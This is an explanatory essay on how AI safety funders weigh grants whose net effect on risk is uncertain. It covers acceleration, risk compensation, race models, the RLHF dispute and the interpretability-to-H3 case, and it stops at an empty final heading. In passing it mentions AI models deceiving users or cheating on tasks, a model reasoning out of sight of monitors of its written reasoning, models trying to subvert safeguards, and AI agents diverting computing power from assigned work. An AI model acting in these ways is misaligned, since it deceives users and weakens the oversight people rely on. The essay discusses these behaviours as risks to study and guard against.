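# Funding research when it is unclear whether a project reduces or raises risk

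## What sign uncertainty is and why funders of AI safety face it

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Charitable foundations and wealthy individuals pay for much of it. Suppose a team of three asks one of these foundations for $600,000 to study the internal workings of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a request is realistic because Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, listed "model transparency" among the five areas in its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research.

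The team wants to do interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a trained AI model and why it produces its outputs. Engineers could use the findings to notice if a model were, for example, deceiving its users. But understanding a model better may also help them build a more powerful one sooner. If the main danger is that powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to control it, the grant could leave the world worse off. Even if the foundation is satisfied that the team is able and honest, it may not know whether the project's success would reduce or raise risk.

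Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action's overall effect is good or bad, as distinct from not knowing how large it is. The term refers to the plus or minus sign in mathematics. A charity that hands out mosquito nets may not know whether a thousand nets will save one child or five, but it has little reason to fear that they will kill anyone, so its uncertainty is about size. Research funders also face the ordinary risk that a project achieves nothing. If a team works for two years and finds no pattern, the foundation loses only the $600,000 it granted, whereas a grant that helps to bring about a disaster does far more harm than that.

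Almost any action might backfire, so sign uncertainty comes in degrees. It matters when the possible harm is likely or bad enough to change the decision.

### The basic concepts

Capabilities are what AI systems can do, safely or not, such as writing working code or finding flaws in other people's code. If the team's findings help a company train a stronger model, that is a capabilities externality, a gain in AI capabilities from safety work. Economists use "externality" for a side effect that falls on people outside a deal.

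A capabilities externality does not necessarily rule out funding. Many funders care about differential progress, which means advancing protective work faster than the work that creates the danger. Suppose a project would bring forward a reliable lie detector for AI by two years and more powerful models by two weeks (these figures are again illustrative). Most funders would support the project, but would reject it if the two figures were swapped.

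The idea already shapes funding calls. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service. It pointed out that the skills a model uses to find and patch software weaknesses can also speed up attacks on unpatched systems. Research that can both reduce and raise risk is called dual-use research. The company hypothesizes that some skills, such as detecting intrusions, help defenders more than attackers, and it wants researchers to test whether they can train a model in those skills while giving it few that mainly help attackers.

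The counterfactual effect of a grant is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. This effect, whether good or bad, is often smaller than it looks. If another foundation would have funded the team anyway, the grant mostly frees up that foundation's money. If engineers at a company would have found the same training trick four months later, the harm is only that the company gets it four months sooner. In both cases the funder has to estimate what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe.

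Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Marginal value is the value of adding one more dollar to a project's existing funding. For the team, the first $400,000 might pay for the core analysis and the last $200,000 for the computing power to repeat it on a much larger model, where the results would be most useful to companies that build such models. Funding the core analysis could then do good even if paying to repeat it does harm, and a funder who asks only whether the project is good will miss that difference.

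### Open Philanthropy's policy in 2020

Most of the money that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gives away comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In a late 2020 post, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, the foundation explained how it chose grants in AI governance, meaning the norms, laws and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI. It was concerned with "transformative AI", software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The foundation could name plenty of intermediate goals that a grant might serve, but it had trouble saying which of them would help bring about a good outcome.

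The foundation's first example was that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might raise it by giving an advantage to developers in less cooperative states with lower safety standards. Its second was that faster AI development might bring economic growth, which might make politics less zero-sum, but might also leave too little time to develop and test safeguards. In both cases, the foundation did not know whether achieving the goal would be good or bad for society in the long run. It distinguished this from the more familiar doubt about whether a goal is achievable.

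Open Philanthropy responded to sign uncertainty with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A project that fails adds nothing to the average benefit, while one that does harm reduces it. In the foundation's example, a one-in-five chance of harm halves the value of a grant. Open Philanthropy practised hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few great successes, but it noted that this approach can tolerate more harmless failures than harmful ones. It also required grants to meet a minimum benefit per dollar. Sign uncertainty often pushed a goal below that minimum, and the foundation then did not pursue it.

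The foundation instead spent part of the money on finding out which goals are good, through grants to the research group GovAI and others. It also backed a few goals it had come to believe in, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems. It paid for scholarships and career support, and for advice to governments from think tanks such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

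It is unclear how much safer these choices were. Better-informed officials may still write regulation without anyone knowing whether it reduces or raises risk, and a scholarship holder may end up building more powerful models. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had no concrete list of good intermediate goals because its views were still shifting. It presumed that even the governance work it admired had improved the odds only very slightly, "typically with some remaining sign uncertainty".

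The foundation had met sign uncertainty more often in governance than in some of its other areas, such as its grants to machine learning researchers for technical work, though it allowed that those carried some too. It did not explain the difference. One plausible explanation is that a law affects every developer at once and its effect depends on how rival companies and states respond, whereas the effects of a research result seem to stay closer to its purpose. But the comparison rests on one funder's impressions from 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. It also becomes less reassuring about technical research as AI companies follow safety work more closely and build on it.

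### A grantmaker's odds

The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, mostly to individuals and new projects, in the hope of improving humanity's long-run prospects. In August 2023, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023) appealed for donations to it. In the discussion that followed, one of the fund's grantmakers, speaking personally, declined to assure a sceptical reader that a donation would certainly do good. The grantmaker doubted that any action in longtermism, the project of improving the far future, could have more than a 60% or 70% chance of being net positive. The most obvious way for the fund to do harm was to advance AI capabilities more than safety.

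The reasoning was mostly theoretical. Any one action, such as lobbying a senator over a bill or studying a particular fault in one type of model, does good only if a long chain of assumptions holds. The grantmaker saw two obstacles to combining many slightly favourable bets into a nearly certain gain. A single terrible grant can wipe out the benefit of all the good ones, and grants that share a worldview can all go wrong together.

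These percentages are a guess by the grantmaker, who warned readers not to rely on them and thought anything from a little over half to about 90% was defensible. The fund also had not kept good track of grants that turned out badly, so nobody there could have checked the guess against its ten worst decisions.

A 65% chance of doing good does not settle whether to make a grant, because the decision also depends on how large the benefit and harm could be. In illustrative units, let the benefit be 10 if things go well and the harm 10 if they go badly. The expected value is then 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 10 = +3, and the grant looks worthwhile. If the harm is 30, the same odds give 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 30 = −4. The grantmaker could therefore hold this view and continue making grants, as the fund did, because someone can expect to do good on average and still think it quite possible that the work will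 turn out to have done harm.

### Who the funders are now

The sums at stake have grown a great deal since then. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from the second half of 2026, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The foundation expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The best overview of the other funders is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026 based on public information and a good deal of guesswork. The table below uses Coefficient's own figures and the bulletin's figures for most of the other funders.

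| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million |
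| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons, a new platform for pooling donors | none | $20 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $3 million a year (rough) | in transition |

Some dollars are counted twice because these funders also give to one another's projects. The Longview figure for 2026 is double the amount for the first half of the year. The bulletin leaves out government institutes, which are also part of the field. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute now hosts research on keeping safeguards effective even when a model tries to subvert them, work that Coefficient Giving had supported at the nonprofit Redwood Research.

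The Survival and Flourishing Fund is small by comparison but has an unusual method, the S-process, in which reviewers estimate the marginal value of money to each applicant and software helps turn their estimates into grants. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that twelve reviewers recommended $34.33 million of grants from a single donor, the Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of the money at about 86%. The fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026.

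Because one foundation outspends all the others, its errors of judgement have wide effects. Coefficient Giving made this point about itself in 2025, when it appealed for more donors who could correct its blind spots. Its example was an error of omission. It had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety work more productive.

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make these decisions. Staff time is now the main constraint at Coefficient Giving, and the foundation has shortened its investigations. A typical grant there needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. The foundation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that would draw mathematicians into AI safety. It is also encouraging grantees to plan for larger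 budgets, including more computing power, and at that scale the next dollar may differ in value from the first. The foundation argues in a post that speed is worth a lot if transformative AI may be only a few years off. The post does not discuss grants that might do harm, and working out whether a grant reduces or raises risk takes time from the same few people.

More money may be coming. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, went public in November 2026, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes what its owners have promised to give away. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund, with no timetable for paying it out. Employees have pledged stock worth an estimated $23 billion, which the company will match with more. The seven cofounders have pledged 80% of their own equity, worth about $112 billion at the offer price,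 but the pledges are not binding, and the cofounders may have to wait up to a year to sell. The gifts Anthropic has already announced go to Bay Area charities, the study of AI's effects on work, a fellowship programme and a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and none of them would pay for the team that wants to look inside language models.

So far, the sale has therefore produced promises and preparation but little new money for safety research. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and that nobody yet knows which causes they will favour. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds. Stan (2026) described this projection in *AI safety's funding wave is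 waiting on the AI IPOs* as conditional on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

Older donors have a stake in the industry too. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of Tallinn and Moskovitz depend heavily on the value of AI companies. Donors with such fortunes have the most to give when capabilities are advancing fastest, and they have a financial reason to be lenient about projects that advance capabilities as a side effect. Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, took one step against this incentive in 2025 when, as Pollard recounts, they moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally.

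## How work meant to reduce risk can raise it

Safety work can do harm in at least five ways, and each depends on different facts. Grantmakers who fear that a safety project will backfire usually worry that it will speed up AI capabilities, which is only one of these ways.

### Five routes to harm

Work meant to reduce risk can raise it most directly by speeding up AI development. When researchers learn something about how models work, a developer can use it to train a better model sooner, which leaves less time for people to build safeguards. This matters only if developers use the finding and would not soon have reached it themselves. Interpretability research is often suspected of having this effect.

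Safety work can also make a product good enough to sell. A company cannot do much business with a chatbot that insults its customers. If researchers train it not to, revenue rises and attracts investors, whose money pays for larger training runs. The research is responsible for this growth only if bad behaviour was holding sales back and the company had no cheaper fix. The harm is greatest when the researchers' method works on today's models but fails on later, more dangerous ones.

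Better safeguards may also lead a developer to build or release something it would otherwise have thought too dangerous. Economists call this risk compensation. It happens only if the developer was holding back out of caution. Tests that wrongly make a model look safe can have the same effect.

Safety work could also raise risk by preventing a small disaster that would have frightened legislators into regulating AI, when that regulation might have prevented a much larger disaster. This argument assumes that the small disaster would be alarming enough to prompt a law, that the law would be a good one, and that the safeguard would fail against the larger disaster. A funder who refused a grant on this basis would be declining to prevent a fairly likely harm for the sake of a speculative benefit. Of the five worries, this is the weakest reason to refuse a grant.

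Finally, young researchers choose directions that have funding. If a well-funded direction is a dead end, the loss is the work they would have done instead. Others use a grant as training and then join an AI company, where they may work on capabilities. Some of them would have joined the company anyway, so the harm again depends on what they would have done without the grant.

### A break-even calculation

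For acceleration, a simple formula gives the trade-off:

net reduction in risk = risk removed by the research − (days of acceleration × risk added per day)

Suppose a grant lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, but each day it brings dangerous AI forward adds 0.01 points (both figures are illustrative). If the grant brings dangerous AI forward by half a day, it still lowers the risk by 0.015 points. At two days the two effects cancel, and at five days the grant raises the risk by 0.03 points.

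The days measure how much sooner AI progress as a whole happens than it would have without the work. A company that gets a training trick four months early does not reach dangerous AI four months early, because one trick accounts for a small part of its progress.

The risk per day is harder to estimate. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as a scenario rather than an estimate. In this scenario, one extra month of delay lowers cumulative hazard, the danger summed over all months, by 0.083. That is about two percentage points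 of probability per month, or 0.07 points per day, so the illustrative grant would break even at about seven hours. Scaling the danger down to Gan's lower case, a 25% chance of catastrophe, gives about 0.04 points per day and eleven hours.

In the model, if the labs moved one more percentage point of their computing power into capability research, the period would end a little over three days sooner. They already devote half to such research, so a published trick that made it 2% more productive would shorten the period by about the same amount. At a 75% risk, that would add roughly 0.23 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, more than ten times what the illustrative grant removes.

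A funder may therefore learn more by studying a project's side effects than by refining estimates of its benefits. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also supports this view. It models a regulator who must set how a lab divides its computing power before knowing how safety research works. In one version of the model, this ignorance raises the risk of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points. Learning whether safety work also advances capabilities eliminates that added risk, while learning whether safety work is unproductive does not reduce it. The result applies only loosely to funders, because in the model a side effect on capabilities makes safety rules less burdensome, and an informed regulator would respond by requiring more safety.

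### When developers spend the added safety

Suppose each unit of a developer's deployment carries a 2% risk of disaster, and research halves it to 1% (these figures are also illustrative). If the developer then deploys three units instead of one, total risk rises from 2% to about 3%. Total risk increases whenever the developer responds to the research by more than doubling deployment.

The idea comes from road safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, though many later studies found little or no such effect. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) applies the idea to a single AI lab, which chooses a level of capabilities, C, after outsiders have done an amount of safety work, S. The probability of survival is e^(−C/S), and the lab's payoff if everyone survives is C + k, where k is how much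 better life without the AI is than a catastrophe. The lab maximizes the product of the two by choosing C = S − k whenever S exceeds k. The probability of survival is then e^(−1 + k/S), which falls as S rises if k is positive. The table works this out for k = 1, in illustrative units.

| Safety work (S) | Capabilities the lab chooses (C) | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
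| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% |
| 8, with C unable to exceed 3 | 3 | 69% |

The last row shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether the lab always has more to gain by going further. Aviation illustrates both possibilities. Trammell points out that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, passengers had almost nothing to gain from reckless flying, so further safety work made each flight much safer.

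Risk compensation is therefore a serious worry only where developers are holding back a good deal. One reader of the 2024 post objected that AI companies were not holding back, so safety work would be straightforwardly good. Trammell largely agreed about the present but thought there was a good chance that this would change. Some evidence now suggests that it has. Gan reports that Anthropic said in its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares, that it has delayed releases and limited access to models so that safety measures could keep pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of several American AI companies also endorsed slowing the development of capabilities in September 2026. This evidence comes from the companies themselves, and they could endorse a slowdown without slowing down. But if the restraint is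 real, funders have more reason to worry about risk compensation, because careful developers have more scope to respond to safety improvements by moving faster.

### What models of a race add

Competition gives developers another reason to use safety gains to build more powerful systems. Robert Trager, a researcher in international governance, and several colleagues built a family of models of this problem. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents one in which companies trade safety against performance. A safety breakthrough lets them build the same system at lower risk, or a more powerful one at the old risk. Competition can eliminate the whole benefit if companies had been somewhat cautious, but the breakthrough always reduces risk if they had already pushed performance as far as practical.

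Even when the benefit is lost, total risk in this model rises only if both the breakthrough helps at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers that combination highly unlikely in practice.

Work meant to reduce risk backfires more easily in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). Two rival states each want to be the first to deploy a technology successfully. Each advances by chance through three levels of knowledge. At every turn, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker one that it understands better, or wait. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, which both states consider worse than losing. At the third level, the technology is safe.

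In one worked example, one state leads and losing would not be very bad for either. If the most powerful version of the technology has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it at every stage. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold off deploying it. Above 20%, the leader can wait too, and if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version. Research that cuts the chance from 21% to 16% therefore raises the overall risk of disaster, because it removes the reason for waiting. Once the chance is below 17%, further cuts lower the overall risk.

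Stafford and colleagues prove that safety work can raise risk between evenly matched rivals when the weaker technology is moderately effective and safe enough. This is also more likely between rivals with little enmity, since they show restraint that safety work could weaken. The sharp jumps in the model partly reflect its design, which gives states only a few versions of the technology to choose from. In their draft, Stafford and colleagues recommend that researchers sometimes hold back a safety result until it is good enough to reduce the danger substantially, or work on the safety of a less powerful version. Trammell similarly advises improving the safety of the system that developers were going to release anyway.

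Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion with different assumptions. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate, and they run no risk as long as that research keeps up with capabilities. Faster safety progress makes it easier for both firms to keep to the safe pace, partly because that pace becomes more profitable. But both may still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as they can develop AI. Safety research makes a gamble less dangerous in the other model, whereas here it raises the pace at which firms can advance without risk. A grant for a method that developers can verify before they proceed looks more like the second case.

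Safety gains can also shrink without anyone choosing to take more risk. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing power from their assigned work. When every firm spends more on checking its agents, useful work increases, wages rise and the agents' useful work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert computing power.

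Safety work can still reduce risk overall when part of its benefit is lost. In Gan's model of a race between three labs, requiring every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of 5%, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. A speed rule that applies to all three labs lowers it to 4.1%. None of these models is based on the observed behaviour of AI companies, so a funder can use them to see which facts matter but not to estimate the size of the effect.

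### The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best historical test case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards making AI do what people want. OpenAI later used it for ChatGPT, whose release in late 2022 set off a rush of investment.

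Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended the work. He argued that researchers learn more about how a basic method fails by building it than by arguing about it, and that more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate before a human judge, need many of the same parts. He also argued that the research had done little to speed up AI, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, companies would increasingly have adopted RLHF anyway, and safety researchers were a small fraction of the people advancing AI. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his own work, including early work on language models, had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

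Critics also complained that RLHF hides problems by making models look well behaved. Christiano replied that developers would have used other quick fixes. He also doubted that superficial faults force people to find deep solutions. The same doubt applies to the hope that a small accident would lead to good regulation.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, was the most persistent critic. He argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots and was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. In his view, ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact mostly to its free and convenient chat interface, and to a public that had not noticed how good language models already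 were.

Both sides had weak evidence. OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with full RLHF. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them, and other changes in training may have affected the comparison. Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, whose behaviour seemed to make it commercially unviable, as an example of what companies could manage without RLHF. But that relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

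Habryka and Christiano were closer on the size of the effect than their opening statements suggest. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion a year, which made an extra $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano could accept that figure, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as average AI investment, and that there was a small chance ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

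At the illustrative rate of 0.01 points per day, losing one to four weeks adds 0.07 to 0.28 points of risk, and RLHF accounts for only part of that. Christiano would consider the rate too high for those years, because so little work on reducing AI risk was done each week in 2018 that losing a week made little difference. Another commenter argued that the research was pointless if companies would have done it anyway and harmful if they would not. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

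Nobody in the exchange gave a comparable figure for the benefits, so it did not settle whether RLHF reduced or raised risk overall. It also left out a possible harm that Trammell raised the following year, which an estimate of days saved does not capture. RLHF made models more reliable, and that may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

### Whether acceleration is harmful at all

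Some researchers doubt that a day of acceleration is harmful. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an argument by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner that societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. Faster growth makes each year more dangerous, but it may also reduce the total risk by shortening the time before a society can afford to protect itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), separates the risk of remaining in a dangerous state from the risk of moving to a new one. As Gan notes, their work concerns the speed of technology as a whole. A safety funder faces a different decision, which is mainly a choice between directions.

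*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that a superintelligent AI with the right goals would also help humanity survive other risky technologies, such as synthetic biology. This is a reason to develop AI faster only if the AI does have the right goals, which is the aim of safety research.

Christiano objects that if safety researchers avoid making AI useful, people will underestimate it for longer, and investors will then put in a lot of money all at once. He argues that most effective safety work happens when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so slowing progress early is a bad trade if it speeds progress up later. One commenter replied that people could also choose not to rush ahead later, and that better AI tools help reckless developers as well as careful ones.

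In Gan's model, slowing down gives researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also means more months living with dangerous systems. If the danger came only from having such systems in use and were the same every month, delay would add risk. The risk per day in the break-even formula would then be negative, and acceleration would count in a grant's favour. In Gan's baseline, most of the danger comes late and safety knowledge accumulates steadily, so delay reduces risk.

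Christiano's defence of early RLHF work is also weaker for a grant made now. With one foundation expecting to commit over $1 billion in a year, the field gets much more done in a week than it did in 2018. It also has far more capable models to study, so losing the same few days should do more harm.

### Whether published ideas now spread faster

About five years passed between the first RLHF experiments at OpenAI and ChatGPT. A similar delay today would outlast Gan's 18-month takeoff period, so a published finding would do little to speed up the takeoff. But AI can now do some of the work of turning an idea into a working program. Claude derived and checked algebra and wrote simulation code for both of Gan's papers, under Gan's direction. Companies also have a lot of computing power for trying ideas. According to Gan, at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of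 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025, though those uses include serving free users and internal use.

None of this measures how quickly companies adopt published research. Gan assumes, without testing it, that AI speeds up AI research by a factor of ten over the takeoff period. Faster research would let a company use a published finding sooner, which adds to the days of acceleration from publishing, but it would also let the company reach the same finding sooner by itself, which reduces them. Publishing therefore does the most harm when a finding is easy to use but hard to discover. For the three-person team that wants to study language models, the foundation would have to estimate how long a company with today's AI would need to make the same discovery, and the five years that RLHF took are a poor guide.

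## Interpretability research as a dual-use grant

The team that asked for $600,000 wants to find out how language models work inside. A language model is a neural network, a huge set of numbers that a training program adjusts until the model predicts text well. Nobody writes its rules by hand, so its developers cannot look them up as they could in ordinary software. Interpretability researchers try to recover some of these rules. They study which of the network's small computing units, called neurons, respond to a given concept and how groups of neurons work together. They also train probes, which are simple classifiers that detect particular patterns in the model's internal activity, such as a sign that it is cheating on a task.

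A developer could use a good probe to catch deception that leaves no trace in what a model writes. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that catching such deception has become more pressing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor the written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at explaining whole networks, but it now favours work that should help safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

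The same understanding has commercial value. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, pointed out in 2025 that banks and operators of safety-critical systems often avoid AI because they cannot set limits on its errors. Mortgage lenders are legally required to explain their decisions, so they may be unable to use opaque models at all. A safety grant that made models explainable would also open those markets.

### Three routes to capabilities

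In 2023 the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether interpretability findings could advance capabilities faster than safety, and described three ways they might advance capabilities. The first is direct insight, where a change that makes a network easier to read also makes it perform better. They knew of no case of this. The second is motivation, where a finding about existing models gives engineers an idea for a new design. They knew of two papers that were examples. The third is faster debugging, because an engineer who can see whether a model has learned a concept does not have to train it, test it and guess what went wrong.

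Hobbhahn and Chan did not find the thin record reassuring. They thought that a tool that is more useful for safety is probably also more useful for capabilities, since both uses depend on how well it explains the model. The tools of 2023 may have done little for capabilities because they were not yet very useful for any purpose.

A clean record is weak evidence that interpretability research is harmless by nature. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that the field is harmless by nature and that its tools have been too weak to do harm. If the chance of a clean record is 95% in the first case and 90% in the second (illustrative figures), seeing one should raise the reviewer's confidence that the field is harmless from 50% to about 51%. The reviewer would learn far more from a period in which the tools clearly worked for safety and engineers still found no other use for them.

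Hobbhahn and Chan also expected a few findings to account for most of the effect, good or bad. A team that has published five minor results without incident has therefore learned little about what a major one would do.

### Hungry Hungry Hippos

The best documented case of motivation began with a finding about Transformers, the design behind today's leading language models. A Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Anthropic researchers found that some parts of this mechanism, which they named induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the model now reads "Mrs", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway". The researchers argued that this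 ability explains most of in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a pattern from the text it is given.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used that finding to improve state space models, a rival to Transformers. State space models read a text while updating a running summary of fixed size. They need less computation than Transformers to process long texts, but at the time they predicted language less well. To find out why, the researchers gave small models two artificial tasks. In the induction-head task, a model must recall the symbol that came after a special marker earlier in a sequence. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and must answer "2". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

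| Two-layer model | Induction-head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D, an existing state space model | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces, another existing one | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3, the new design | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The failures suggested that existing state space models could not remember a symbol after a particular event or compare symbols far apart. H3 adds both abilities by stacking two state space models. One keeps the most recent symbols, and the other can store a symbol until the end of the text. Multiplications between them act as gates. To learn the pair "a 3", the layer stores "3" long-term only if the preceding symbol was "a", and releases it only when "a" appears again.

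The gain carried over to ordinary text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The two older state space designs scored 24.9 and 24.0, H3 scored 21.0, and a Transformer of similar size scored 20.6. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers scored 19.6, but Gated State Spaces with two attention layers scored 19.8, so most of the H3 hybrid's lead over the Transformer did not depend on H3.

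Only part of the idea came from interpretability. Fu and colleagues took the gating from linear attention, a variant of attention that uses less compute, and associative recall from another paper. They also wrote a faster algorithm for running state space models on graphics chips, which did not draw on the work on induction heads. The Anthropic research gave them a test that showed the weakness much more clearly than associative recall did, and a reason to think the weakness mattered. A team without that research might have reached the same diagnosis later.

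The paper alarmed some safety researchers. In 2023, the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented it as the first real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical, though its author doubted that H3 would shorten the time to powerful AI by much. The creators of Hyena, a design that built on H3, also credited research on how Transformers work. In the discussion, Chan replied that engineers had credited interpretability for earlier advances, but that as far as Chan knew, none had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or kept working as models grew.

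No public evidence seems to connect H3 to the leading models of 2025 and 2026, although their developers disclose little about their designs. The tests, however, have remained in use. *Zoology* (2023) continued the work on recall in efficient language models and cited both H3 and the induction-heads research. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) still uses associative recall to compare state space models, and describes how the newer Mamba and Mamba-2 designs retrieve information by content in a way that resembles attention. Mamba's designers could have developed this kind of retrieval without H3. A reviewer assessing the induction-heads research now would probably estimate that it sped up overall AI progress by days or less, but with little confidence, because the same finding could have contributed to unpublished work at any large company.

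### What researchers concluded

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported interpretability research and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But Soares expected that if the field became good enough to matter for safety, it would find serious capability improvements before it could prevent a catastrophe. Soares therefore thought researchers should stop working in the open before they reached that point. Soares admitted that secrecy slows research, and thought that people publishing outright capabilities work should stop publishing first.

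One reader replied that Soares was treating interpretability as a search for a big insight, when much of it is building software tools, which improve because thousands of people use them and complain. The reader would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could by then look inside their models. At the illustrative rate of 0.01 percentage points of risk per day, six months of acceleration adds about 1.8 percentage points, so the tools would have to remove more risk than that. Another reader thought engineers would turn to interpretability more as models grew, because designing them by trial and error was becoming too expensive.

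Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, cared more about which projects people choose than about what they publish. Nanda wanted a large field that included academics keen on capabilities, and accepted that such a field could not promise to do no harm. Nanda thought tracking indirect effects was too difficult to be worth the paralysis it causes, especially among beginners, whose first projects are unlikely to advance anything. But Nanda still thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help capabilities work without improving anyone's understanding of models.

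Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, took a stricter view. He argued that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it, because secrets leak and others copy them. He wanted people who do take on risky projects to have no financial stake in the result. He also noted that most techniques for making networks more readable had made them perform worse, which is a reason to publish those techniques.

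Some people thought the worry was misplaced. In another exchange, one researcher argued that transparency research had almost no side effects on AI capabilities, and asked for one state-of-the-art advance that it had decisively influenced. The best answer anyone offered was the Hyena architecture, which did not meet that standard. But weak interpretability tools would also explain the lack of examples, which is the problem Hobbhahn and Chan raised.

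In the discussion of H3, one commenter took the opposite view, that interpretability is harmful overall because anyone can use a finding for capabilities or for safety, and capabilities work is easier and has more people doing it. The commenter preferred research aimed narrowly at models' values. Another participant objected that if capabilities are easy to improve, engineers already have many ways to do it and one more may add little, whereas a single workable approach to a hard safety problem could help a great deal. A finding can therefore add more to safety than to capabilities even when most people who read it use it for something else.

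### The record by 2025

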